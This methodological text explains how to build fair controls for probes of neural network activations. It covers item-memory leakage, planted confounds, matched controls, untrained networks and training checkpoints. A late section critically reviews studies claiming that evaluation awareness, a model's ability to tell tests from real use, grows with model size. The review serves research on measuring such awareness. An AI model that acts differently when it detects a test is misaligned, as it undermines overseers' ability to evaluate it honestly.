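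Their shuffled-label control, by contrast, sometimes failed. They shuffled labels within groups, which roughly preserved the share of positive examples in each video source. On one dataset, that share ranged from 0.573 to 0.903 across sources. The probe could tell the sources apart, so it scored 0.578 even with shuffled labels. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore compare the real score of 0.827 on that dataset with 0.578 instead of 0.5.

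A control that should score at chance by design can still expose mistakes in the train-test split. Ben-Ami and colleagues asked two questions about the same frames, one answerable from those frames and the other not. A probe on the unprocessed image features should therefore have scored 0.500. When the split put one question in training and the other in testing, the probe scored 0.069. It had probably learned to associate the frames with one label and was then tested on the same frames with the opposite label. Item memory can therefore push a score below chance, so it is worth checking for scores below 0.5 as well as above it.

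Epidemiologists also worry about negative controls that no bias could affect. Schuemie's *Method Validity* gives the example of the last digit of a social security number, which is essentially random and so useless as a control. It contrasts this with a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that included broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy as controls. Two of the three were significantly associated with multiple sclerosis, which suggested that the study was biased.

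An experimenter can often spot a useless control before running it by working out what it would score if the confound were at full strength. If it would still score 0.5, the control can't detect that confound.

### Planting a confound of known size

The tests so far check for item memory. To check whether a control carries topic recognition or word choice, the experimenter can add one of these confounds and see whether the control detects it.

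For example, she could randomly split a set of benign prompts into two groups and add a mention of gardening to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. She would then transform all the prompts, train a probe to tell the groups apart using some of the untransformed prompts, and test it on the transformed versions of the others. Because neither group is harmful and the test prompts are new to the probe, it can succeed only by detecting the gardening topic, apart from chance differences between the groups.

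The size of the planted confound is easy to calculate. If the topic appears in a share *q* of one group and 1 − *q* of the other, a probe that reads it perfectly and uses nothing else has

AUROC = q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q) = q

The first term is the chance that the positive example has the topic and the negative one doesn't, and the second is half the chance of a tie. Planting the topic in 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones therefore gives a score of at most 0.80 on average. If the probe scores 0.75 in the tested condition and 0.50 in the control, the control doesn't capture topic recognition, and its floor will be too low for any dataset whose classes differ by topic.

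The experimenter has to plant the topic in the text before transforming it. If she added a fixed vector to the activations instead, the probe would detect it in every condition, including those where the model can't read the text. The control would appear to carry the confound because detecting the topic would no longer depend on the model's ability to read the transformed text. Putting the word in the untransformed wrapper would be misleading for the same reason.

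Schuemie warns of a related mistake in epidemiology. Researchers test their methods by taking a control with no real effect and adding simulated cases of illness among people exposed to a drug. Doubling the number of cases in that group, for example, makes the true relative risk two. But if they add the cases at random, the new cases lack the confounding of the real ones, and the method appears to handle confounding better than it does. Schuemie and his colleagues therefore use patients' earlier medical records to predict who would become ill, then draw the simulated cases from those predictions. This still misses some kinds of bias, such as certain measurement errors.

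A planted topic can also be unrealistic. One conspicuous word may survive a transformation that destroys the subtler differences between real harmful and benign prompts, or may be destroyed by one that preserves them. The experimenter can make the planted topic more realistic by using cues from her own dataset, such as the words that best separate the two classes, and by varying their strength. The control has failed if even a strong cue is detectable in the tested condition but not in the control. Even if that cue is detectable in both, other cues may not be detectable in the control.

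Researchers can also plant item memory by repeating some items in the fitting data. In a class-mean probe, an item entered five times contributes five times as much to the mean as an item entered once. The repeated items' advantage over the others should grow in any condition that carries item memory and stay near zero in one that doesn't. The effect is smaller in logistic regression, because each item's contribution to the weights shrinks as the probe becomes more confident about it.

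### Plotting the confound against ability

An experimenter whose conditions cover a range of abilities can plot the strength of the confound against the restatement rate. She could measure that strength by the seen–unseen gap, the score on random labels or the response to a planted topic, preferably on the normal scale. A flat line supports using zero-ability controls. If the line rises, those controls are unsuitable for any condition the model can read, and the plot shows how far off the floor is likely to be.

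Points at both ends aren't enough to show the shape of the curve. In the constructed example, the normal-scale gap is 1.00 with everything preserved, but a straight line through the gaps with nothing and half preserved would predict 1.26. An experimenter who corrected her floor by extending the line from low abilities would overestimate the memory in fully readable conditions.

The restatement rate may also be a poor measure of how much of an item's identity survives. As in the numerical study, activations can carry information that the model fails to express, so conditions with a restatement rate of zero could still differ widely in item memory. If the gap varies among the supposed controls by more than the random splits can explain, the experimenter shouldn't average them into a single floor.

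Transformations also differ in ways other than the model's ability to restate the prompts. To hold the transformation constant, the experimenter can choose a condition where the model restates only some prompts, and compare the gap for those prompts with the gap for the rest. If memory depends on ability, the gap should be larger for the prompts the model can restate. The two groups may still differ in length or in how common their wording is, so she should match them on both. She should also use unpublished prompts, because the model may restate well-known ones from its memory of training.

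## Building a matched control

When a confound grows with the model's ability, a fair control needs inputs that the model processes as well as it processes the tested inputs. Sometimes the experimenter can instead remove the confound from the probe's reading, so the control doesn't have to include it. None of the options below covers every confound, and most experiments need at least two of them.

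| Design | Removes | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level holdout | The probe's item memory | The model's own memory, topic, surface cues | Fewer items to fit on |
| Readable inputs without the target | Confounds as strong in the new inputs as in the tested ones | Confounds that are weaker in the new inputs | Writing and checking new inputs |
| Comparison within one category | Whatever is constant in that category | Everything that still varies | Fewer items per comparison |
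| Labels shuffled within groups | Whatever the grouping variable predicts | Everything else | Groups that contain both labels |

### Holding out every version of an item

An item-level holdout takes six steps:

1. Give each item an identifier and attach it to every version of that item, whether plain, transformed or translated.
2. Randomly divide the identifiers into a fitting set and a test set, and use the same division for every condition.
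3. Choose the layer and the penalty using the fitting set only, then fit the probe on the plain versions.
4. Score the probe on the test items in every condition, including the controls.
5. Repeat with many new divisions.
6. Average each condition's scores, and recompute the floor from the controls' held-out scores.

Without step 3, the test items could influence the choice of layer, as they may have in the safety-classifier study. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided a similar problem when they chose the penalty on large weights. For each held-out fold, they compared eight penalties by cross-validation within the other four folds, then refitted the probe on all four with the best penalty.

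Recomputing the floor keeps the comparison fair, because a floor from probes fitted on all the items would differ from a held-out reading in fitting-set size as well as in item memory. Using the same splits everywhere also lets the experimenter subtract the control's score from the reading within each split, which partly cancels the effect of an unusually easy or hard set of test items.

Holding out items leaves less data for fitting the probe, by an amount that depends on the split. In the constructed example from earlier, with 200 items and everything surviving the transformation, a probe fitted on half the items scores 0.84 on new ones. Fitting on four fifths raises this to 0.87, close to the 0.88 of a probe fitted on all 200. Five folds are therefore better for the reading, while an even split gives equally large groups for measuring the seen–unseen gap.

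A holdout also does nothing about the model's own memory of published items, which still calls for unpublished ones.

### Choosing what to keep together

The split has to keep together everything a probe could recognise as the same thing, which may be more than the versions of one item. Yen (2026) found this in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a study of language models that break a biography into separate factual claims. After Yen changed a year in the biography, the model sometimes wrote the original year from its own knowledge. To detect such cases, Yen fitted probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with passages in which a wrong answer replaces the correct one. Each example came in two versions, one where the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge and one where it doesn't.

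When Yen split the data at random, one version of an example often ended up in the training set and the other in the test set. As in Ben-Ami and colleagues' video study, the probe had therefore learned near-copies of the test items with the opposite labels. Its test accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions in the same set raised it to 0.56.

The algebra of item memory shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test item has a relative in the fitting set, and the two share a fraction ρ of their peculiarities. In the notation used earlier, the test item's mean margin is

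same label: c|μ|² + r·ρ·s²/n

opposite label: c|μ|² − r·ρ·s²/n

In the constructed example, *s²/n* is 1. Suppose the content term |μ|² is only 0.25 at some layer. A relative with the opposite label and ρ = 0.6 then gives a plain test item a margin of 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, so the probe is wrong more often than right. A paraphrase with the same label would raise the margin to 0.85. Scores are therefore inflated when paraphrase families are split and deflated when contrast pairs are. Both effects are proportional to *r*, so a zero-ability floor doesn't capture them either.

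The right unit follows from how the dataset was made:

- If the prompts are unrelated, the unit is the prompt with all its transformed versions.
- If the dataset contains rewordings, the unit is the whole paraphrase family.
- If each positive example has a negative counterpart on the same subject, the unit is the pair. The safety-classifier study had 200 prompts but only 100 such units.
- If one input yields many activation vectors, the unit is the input, as in Mehrafarin and Konstas's split by question.

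Splitting the data by larger units leaves fewer independent groups to divide. If the experimenter held out whole topics, the fitting set might contain nothing like the test items, and that alone could cause a low score.

Correcting the unit also doesn't determine which layer to use. With pairs kept together, Yen's probes averaged 0.88 on held-out NQ-Swap examples at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. But when Yen compared claims that restored the original year with claims that copied the altered one, the layer-20 probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and the layer-28 probe had one of 0.98.

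### Readable inputs without the target

For confounds other than item memory, the experimenter can write inputs that the model processes equally well but that lack the target. Rupa and Andy (2026) did this in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, where the target was memorisation and they looked for a general sign of it in a model's activations. The confound was that a probe can separate almost any two wordings of a text.

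They took texts that a model could reproduce, such as software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each in the same style that it could not. They fitted a probe to tell originals from paraphrases, leaving out one text at a time, and scored it on the text they had left out. For the control, they wrote a second paraphrase of every text and had a probe tell the first paraphrase from the second. Neither is memorised, so any success comes from differences in wording. The quantity they report is

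gap = accuracy(original against paraphrase) − accuracy(paraphrase against paraphrase)

With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 0.5. With two paraphrases, it reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and about 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. A study that used only shuffled labels would therefore have counted much of the difference in wording as memorisation. The average gap across layers was 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.297 for Mistral-7B and 0.347 for Pythia-70M, the smallest of the three models.

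The two comparisons are imperfectly matched. The MIT licence begins by granting permission, but both of its paraphrases deny it, so the real comparison contains a difference in meaning that the control lacks. The originals are also natural text, while the paraphrases are edited and less predictable to the model. A probe could use either difference to separate originals from paraphrases without detecting memorisation.

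Rupa and Andy also applied a GPT-2 Medium probe to 19 legal passages that the model had not memorised. The probe classed only 14.9% of them as memorised, so it wasn't simply recognising legal language. But when they gave memorised and control texts on Pythia-70M the same opening and a similar mix of words, held-out accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73. This is above chance, but it suggests that vocabulary accounts for a good part of the higher accuracies.

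Yen used a similar control for a different confound. The probe was meant to detect conflict between the model's knowledge and the text, but it might only have detected that the model was recalling information instead of copying it. Yen therefore tested the probe on biographies with no altered facts, where recall could occur without conflict, and compared 308 claims that restated the text with 157 that added remembered details. At layer 28, the AUROC was 0.665, against 0.98 for the comparison with altered years. Recall alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the higher score, although Yen treats this result as indicative because the claims also differ in topic.

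### Holding the confound constant

If experimenters can't reproduce a confound in a control, they may be able to hold it constant. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Many question sets mix easy questions about older subjects with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Nearly all the questions the model answers correctly are then about older subjects, so a probe can succeed by detecting how recent the subject is.

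The study adds 153 obscure questions about older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. The answers were probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B answered only 33.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 62.2% of the well-known older questions and 19.5% of the recent ones. With these additions, the older questions include enough failures to fit and score a probe on them alone, so the probe can't rely on whether a question is about a recent event.

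The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the best classifier given only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area.

| What the probe predicts | Questions used | Most common label | Best question-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | All 784 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| Correct answer | 296 older ones | 0.527 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| Correct answer | 153 obscure ones | 0.667 | 0.830 | 0.805 |
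| Refusal or wrong answer | 393 recent ones | 0.626 | 0.774 | 0.870 |

On the older questions, the probe is 32 points better than always giving the most common label, but only 3 points better than the question-only classifier, and its accuracy varies by about 4 points between folds. On the obscure questions, it does slightly worse than that classifier. Removing recency wasn't enough because other features of the questions still predict which ones the model gets right. In the last row, where all the questions are recent, the probe has a margin of nearly 10 points when separating refusals from wrong answers, so the design can also produce evidence in a probe's favor.

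Restricting the comparison reduces the sample size. With only 153 obscure questions, accuracy varied by about 6 points between folds, so the experiment could easily miss a modest real signal. The restriction also limits what the comparison can test. The model never refused an older question, so the older questions can't be used to study refusals.

### A two-part control for contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data. To test for contamination with a probe, an experimenter compares benchmark questions with questions the model hasn't been trained on, but the two sets may also differ in style or subject. *Excess Separability* therefore argues for a two-part control. The first part is the usual refit of the probe on random labels, and the second is the strongest classifier that can separate the two sets without the tested model's own processing.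 This classifier combines the average of the token embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length, and probabilities from a separate model.

Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's proved unsafe. In simulations without any contamination, the study enlarged the classifier from 96 input features to 1,200. Its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 because more features are harder to fit with the same data. The probe then appeared to beat it, and the false positive rate rose from 3% to almost 99%. A weak baseline makes any probe look good, and too many features can weaken a baseline, as can too few.

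The study uses something closer to a matched control. It splits uncontaminated questions into two groups that differ on a surface feature, searching for a split that is about as easy to detect at the embedding layer as the difference between the benchmark and the comparison set. It then measures how accuracy changes from layer to layer for the split and for the benchmark comparison. Contamination would show up as a difference between the two patterns.

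On WikiMIA, a test set whose two halves come from different periods, a surface classifier with no access to the tested model scored about 0.856, and *Excess Separability* gives no verdict. A better test used a model whose developers had added randomly chosen benchmark questions to its training data, either 7 or 50 times each. Random assignment is the best match available, and as expected, the surface classifier scored only 0.508 to 0.515. But the method found no contamination even at 50 repetitions, which shows that a test can be too insensitive to find its target even after a control removes the confound.

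### Shuffling labels within groups

A within-group shuffle needs no new inputs. The experimenter groups the examples by the confound, then shuffles the labels only among examples with the same value. The safety-classifier study shuffled labels among prompts of similar length. The grouping variable alone predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the real ones.

Suppose half of the activation vectors come from early in a chain of reasoning and half from late in it, and that 40% of the early ones and 10% of the late ones are positive. Then 80% of the positives are early, compared with 40% of the negatives. A probe that detects only whether a vector is early has

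AUROC = 0.8 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.70

An ordinary shuffle would give a control score of 0.5, which would make the probe appear to have found something. Shuffling within the early and late groups keeps their rates at 40% and 10%, so a control probe can also reach 0.70.

Position in the chain was a confound for Mehrafarin and Konstas because copying an early state into the direct-answer run succeeded more often than copying a late one. To control for this, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, separately within each fold, and refitted the probe. The control probes averaged 0.552 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.532 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the real probes averaged 0.836 and 0.796. Position therefore explains little of the result. However, the gap between real and control scores varied by task, and was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

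This shuffle controls only for position. Copying also succeeds more often on some questions than on others, and for 350 of LLaMA's 9,120 questions it never succeeded. A probe that detects how hard a question is could therefore beat the control without distinguishing useful states from useless ones within a chain. Shuffling labels among the states of a single question would control for difficulty. But each chain has only one state at each position, so controlling for both position and difficulty would require grouping neighbouring positions together. Each additional grouping variable makes the groups smaller, and shuffling has no effect in a group whose labels are all the same.

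### A worked example: truth in two languages

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher fits a probe on true and false statements in English and wants to know whether it also detects truth when the statements are translated. The model reads language A well but can't read language B, whose script makes even names unrecognisable to it. She confirms both by asking the model to translate the statements back into English.

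She collects 200 facts and writes three statements about each. For the capital of Australia, the true statement names Canberra, one false statement names Sydney and the other names Perth. She fits the probe on the true statements and the false statements like the Perth one. The probe could separate these by truth, or by how strongly the two names in a statement are associated, since Australia and Canberra appear together in more texts than Australia and Perth do.

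A model can use this association only if it can read the names, so the confound is absent in language B. The Sydney statements are the matched control. They are false, like the Perth statements, but Sydney is strongly associated with Australia, as Canberra is. The experimenter measures association by counting how often the names occur together in a large collection of text, and drops any fact where the false name has a clearly weaker association than the true one. She also drops facts that the model gets wrong when asked directly in either English or language A, because a model that answers that Sydney is the capital might represent that statement as true.

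The other confounds need their own controls:

| Confound | Control | Result that would count against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's item memory | Keep all statements about a fact, in every language, on one side of the split | The score in language A falls to the control's level |
| Length and other surface cues | Score the same probe in language B | The score in language B matches that in language A |
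| Traces of the translation process | Fit a classifier on the translated text alone, with the same splits | The classifier does as well as the probe |
| Association between names | Compare the two kinds of false statement in language A | The probe separates them as well as it separates true from false |
| The model's memory of whole sentences | Use unusual wording that nobody is likely to have published | The score falls sharply with the new wording |

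The last control is only partial. The model must have seen a fact during training to know it, so new wording can't fully separate knowing the fact from having often seen it stated.

She scores only facts absent from the fitting set. If language B were her only control, two possible outcomes would look the same.

| AUROC on held-out facts | If the probe detects truth | If it detects association |
|---|---|---|
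| English, Canberra type against Perth type | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Language A, Canberra type against Perth type | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Language B, Canberra type against Perth type | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Language A, Sydney type against Perth type | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Language A, Canberra type against Sydney type | 0.81 | 0.53 |

In both columns, the reading of 0.86 is far above the floor of 0.55 from language B, but the matched control differs. If the probe detects truth, it should barely distinguish two false statements, so the control scores 0.58, which leaves most of the reading unexplained. If the probe detects association, the control scores 0.84, almost the same as the reading.

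The last row makes the same comparison without subtraction, because Canberra and Sydney statements differ in truth but are about equally associated with Australia. With 100 held-out facts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.53 would be no evidence that the probe detects truth, while 0.81 would be strong evidence. A low score in this row, like any failed transfer, wouldn't show that the model fails to represent truth in language A.

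### Setting the line

The control and the reading should differ in the target and as little else as possible. They should use the same splits, number of fitting items, rule for choosing a layer and kind of probe. In one of its two simulations, *Excess Separability* found a false-positive rate of 0.217 when it estimated the baseline from half as many items as the main comparison, and 0.067 when the numbers were equal. The other simulation showed no such difference, but equal numbers are easy to arrange if the experimenter plans for them.

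The experimenter should report the spread of the difference over splits alongside its average, and should measure that spread over independent units. Rupa and Andy had seven texts for GPT-2 Medium and placed 24 openings in front of each. Resampling the openings gave a 95% interval of 0.184 to 0.203 for the gap, but when they left out one text at a time, the gap ranged from 0.095 to 0.250. The second range better shows how much the result depends on the choice of texts.

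The control is an estimate too, and its uncertainty adds to that of the reading. If σ₀ is the standard deviation of the result when no target is present and σ_b is that of the control, the combined figure is

σ = √(σ₀² + σ_b²)

*Excess Separability* reported one result with p = 0.0075, or about 2.4 standard deviations. When the study repeated the control with eight random divisions, σ_b was 1.31 times σ₀. This made the combined standard deviation 1.65σ₀, which reduced the result to about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the p-value to 0.0745. The study withdrew the finding.

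Even with a well-matched control, a probe's high score may not be unusual, because random directions can score high too. In Yen's comparison of restored and copied years, the middle 95% of random directions at layer 28 had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The probe's 0.98 lay outside that range, but its significance after correcting for the 21 layers tested depended on how the random directions were drawn. Yen recommends publishing the probe's scores at every layer, along with scores for the matched control, random directions and a probe fitted directly on the tested data.

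Sometimes no matched control exists. In the translation example, the experimenter might find only a dozen facts with a false answer that is as strongly associated as the true one and that the model rejects in both languages. She would then have no usable estimate of what association contributes in language A. She should report the reading and the score in language B, and classify language A as unmeasured, however large the difference between them.

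## Untrained and weaker models as controls

An experimenter can also leave the input readable and remove ability from the model, usually by probing an untrained network with random weights. Such a network contains nothing that a model has to learn, but it preserves much of the information in its input, because each token gets its own vector and the layers mix these vectors while keeping them distinct. An untrained network is therefore a reasonable floor for surface cues. For a confound that grows with ability, it has the same flaw as an unreadable cipher, because it measures the *M* term of the earlier decomposition where that term is weak.

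### Random tags on trained and untrained GPT-2

The most direct evidence comes from *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word type a fixed random tag, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They compared three ways of extracting the tag: a linear probe on the last layer, an MLP on a weighted mix of all 12 layers, and prompting, which has no separate classifier. For prompting, they put 200 vectors in front of the text and trained them to make the model itself produce the right tag as its next token.

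| Accuracy (%) | Real tags, trained | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, trained | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.58 |

All three methods recalled random tags better on the trained network, by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting.

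Li and colleagues found two conflicting results when they tested prompting as a probe. On a network with random weights, prompting did little better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggested that it learns little on its own. Yet its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods, at 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe, which suggested the opposite. They traced the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags, which would mean that the choice of network doesn't affect accuracy on a control task. They concluded that this accuracy depends on the representations as well as the probe.

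Suppose an experimenter uses the random network's 47.89 to estimate how much of the MLP's 94.01 could be memory. That estimate is about 22 points too low, because the MLP can reach 69.58 on the trained network by memory alone. For prompting, the same calculation gives 61 points. These figures are rough, because real and random tags aren't equally easy to memorise.

Unlike a cipher that the model can't read, random weights don't remove item memory completely. The same word always starts from the same vector, so the linear probe's 35.76 is far above 6.58. It is less clear why the trained network makes memorising easier. Its activations may make a word's identity easier to separate from the context. But Li and colleagues fitted each probe with a single pass through the data, so the probes may have learned more slowly from random activations. Fitting them for longer would help decide between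 these explanations.

There seems to be no direct replication on a larger model or with several sets of random weights. The closest later evidence is *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023), which compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomised versions on 17 datasets. The study removed test items that could be answered by looking them up in the probe's training data. On one part-of-speech dataset, this lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 15% on BERT and by 72% on random BERT, leaving 81.6% and 17.4%. The random version of a model lost more accuracy than the trained one on 11 of the 17 datasets.

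The two findings are compatible, even though the untrained networks depend more on memory here. A probe on an untrained network scores low, and nearly all of that score comes from memory. A trained network makes more memory available, but a probe fitted on real labels may not need most of it. An untrained floor can therefore also be too high, if it includes lookups that the probe on the trained network doesn't need. The filter exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it keeps only the items on which a lookup fails, so a probe that relies on lookup is bound to do badly. Keeping every test word out of the fitting data for both networks would prevent memory from making the floor too high or too low.

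### When an untrained network is informative

An untrained network is a good control when the rival explanation doesn't depend on training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Its training rewards drug-likeness, a score that chemistry software computes from a molecule's structure. Linear probes on its activations for 32,054 molecules predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Those results alone might suggest that the network had learned some medicinal chemistry.

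The same architecture with random weights gave an R² of 0.581. Across all 11 properties that A S and colleagues probed, training improved the score by at most 0.036, and the untrained network scored slightly higher on molecular size. The input already contains the structure that determines these properties, and even random layers preserve enough of it for a linear probe, so the confound was fully present in the control.

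The probes score almost the same on the untrained SynFlowNet as on the trained one, so their scores show no effect of training. Training did change the network, since only the trained one can design high-scoring molecules, but these probes can't detect what changed. A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, but the gap of 0.005 is so small that another set would probably not change the conclusion.

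One set of random weights may not be enough for a control. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained models of electrical brain recordings with random versions of the same architectures. The random versions did at least as well as the pretrained ones for three of six models on sleep staging and three of six on emotion recognition. Two independent random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115 (0.857 against 0.741). On another task, pretraining helped five of the six models, but only by 0.032 to 0.065.

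If results from random versions are normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 between two of them implies a standard deviation of about 0.027. The mean of five versions would have a standard error of 0.012, which is small enough to detect most of those gains.

An untrained network can also expose a flaw in a matched control. Rupa and Andy's memorisation gap is the difference between two comparisons, originals against paraphrases and one set of paraphrases against another. It should be zero for a network that has never seen any text. On seven texts, they found an average gap of 0.188 in a randomly initialised Pythia-70M, against 0.323 in the trained one. More than half of the trained model's average gap could therefore come from differences in wording that the second set of paraphrases didn't reproduce.

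The two networks differ more in the deeper layers. The random network's gap peaks at 0.327 after the first layer and falls to −0.042 by the sixth, while the trained network's gap peaks at 0.643 after the fourth layer and is still 0.241 after the sixth. Differences in wording that are still detectable with random weights can't explain the 0.241. Differences in meaning, like the one between the MIT licence and its paraphrases, might explain it, since only a trained network could represent them.

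### Random weights and random inputs

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports very different floors from several controls on the same models. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. To score a feature, a language model describes what activates it, then uses that description to judge which examples mark the tokens that activate the feature. The AUROC of these judgements measures how interpretable the feature is. The choice of control raises the same question for this method as for probes.

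They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first control, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. In the third, they used the weights from before training. In the fourth, they kept the trained weights but fed the model random noise instead of embeddings, with a new random vector each time a token occurred.

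| Control | Does a token always get the same vector? | Are the weights on the trained model's scale? | What remains of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised weights | Yes | Yes | Only the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomised weights, trained embeddings | Yes | Yes | The embeddings and the scale |
| Weights from before training | Yes | Not necessarily | Nothing |
| Noise as input | No | Yes | All the weights, but no text to process |

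For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores from the randomised networks overlapped with those from the trained one, while the noise-input control was near chance. This is probably because many features respond to a single token. Such features are easy to describe, and a random network can produce them as long as each token always has the same vector. Noise inputs remove that consistency. An experimenter who used only the noise control would have seen the trained model score far above it and might have attributed the difference to learned computation.

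The randomised networks are the better control here because they keep the confound, but they aren't interchangeable. On several measures, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is due to the scale of the weights, so an experimenter who wants an untrained baseline should at least match the trained model's weight scale.

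They also found that the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens separates trained from random networks. Entropy is low if the feature responds to one token and high if it responds to many. It rose in later layers of the trained models and tended to stay lower in the randomised models. But it was also high for noise inputs, where no feature can be specific to a token. High entropy is therefore evidence of learned features only when the interpretability score is also good, and the two floors rule out different mistakes.

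### Following a model through training

Language-model developers sometimes publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. These form a series of models with the same architecture and increasing ability, starting with the untrained network. A confound can grow from one checkpoint to the next along with the target.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The study probed weights instead of activations, using the vectors that the model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. It fitted a probe for each of 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. Accuracy was averaged over the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

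Comparing those two numbers would attribute the whole rise to word meaning. But words in a category can also resemble each other in frequency or length, and training can make a token's vector reflect such properties. He and colleagues therefore compared the probe with three controls over the course of training:

- a classifier given only each token's frequency, length, vector norm, spacing and general type;
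- probes for random sets of tokens matched to the real categories on those properties;
- probes fitted after shuffling the labels among tokens with similar properties.

The first control predicted some categories well early in training, which a floor from the untrained network would not have shown. The median probe outperformed this control from step 512 of 143,000 onward. At that step, 33 of the 35 categories also exceeded the 95th percentile of both other controls, and by step 1,000 all of them did. Item memory doesn't explain the result either, since the final median fell only to 0.841 when He and colleagues kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split.

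A token's vector norm, for example, changes as the model learns, unlike its frequency in a fixed collection of text, so tokens have to be matched on norm again at each checkpoint. Tokens matched on norm at the end of training may be badly matched at step 512.

Early checkpoints also make unreliable zero-ability controls if the experimenter judges ability by the model's answers. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred "are" to "is". At step 512, its choices were at chance, but a linear probe on its final activations could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly. If an experimenter had used this checkpoint as a zero-ability control for subject number, the control would already have encoded the information being probed for.

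### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

When researchers claim that larger models represent something more strongly, the smaller models serve as controls for the larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) made such a claim about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then used this direction to score 400 prompts from another dataset. Each model's result was the largest distance between any layer's AUROC and 0.5. This distance tended to rise with model size.

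These scores may not measure evaluation awareness, because a probe mistook chats for tests once they had a benchmark's layout. Devbunova argues that the datasets in this line of research rarely separate layout from context, so a probe that transfers between them may still depend on layout. She doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness, and her result doesn't show how the probe's reliance on layout changes with model size.

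*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines the 400 prompts that Chaudhary and colleagues used. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier given only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. A direction that responds to layout could therefore score well without any information about testing.

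Noël also varied the text used to suggest a test or ordinary use. Pairing six versions of each gave 36 directions per model, which Noël scored on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and log model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 directions and negative for 15. Correlations over four models are often large by chance, but the slopes were largely reproducible across separate halves of the prompts. The range was similarly wide in two other model families. The range also includes the correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported and an opposite one from a later study by Manek.

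Noël set a floor for each model using directions with no content. He made them from the paired prompts in Manek's released data by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test, then averaging the differences. On four models with two prompt formats each, these directions reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the scoring rule accepts the best layer and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190 and the floors were 0.220 and 0.203.

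Noël couldn't run this check on Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models. He could only correct for choosing the best layer, which lowered the correlation with model size from 0.600 to 0.561. The trend remains, but this correction only accounts for luck in choosing the layer. If larger models separate layouts more strongly, that would also produce a trend that remains after the correction.

Another weakness is that Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family because its smaller models scored unusually high, which they linked to reports of contamination. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones with 18 of the 36 directions. The pattern may therefore depend on the prompts, although contamination remains possible.

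### What a control has to show at each size

Some controls can't settle this dispute because their scores don't vary with the model. The word-count classifier never uses a model, so subtracting its score leaves any trend unchanged. Shuffled labels can't reveal a confound that grows with model size if probe accuracy on them stays at chance for every model. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes 13 models, with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, for a three-way property of the evidence given to them. Accuracy with shuffled labels stayed at chance, between 0.326 and 0.341, while accuracy with real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.

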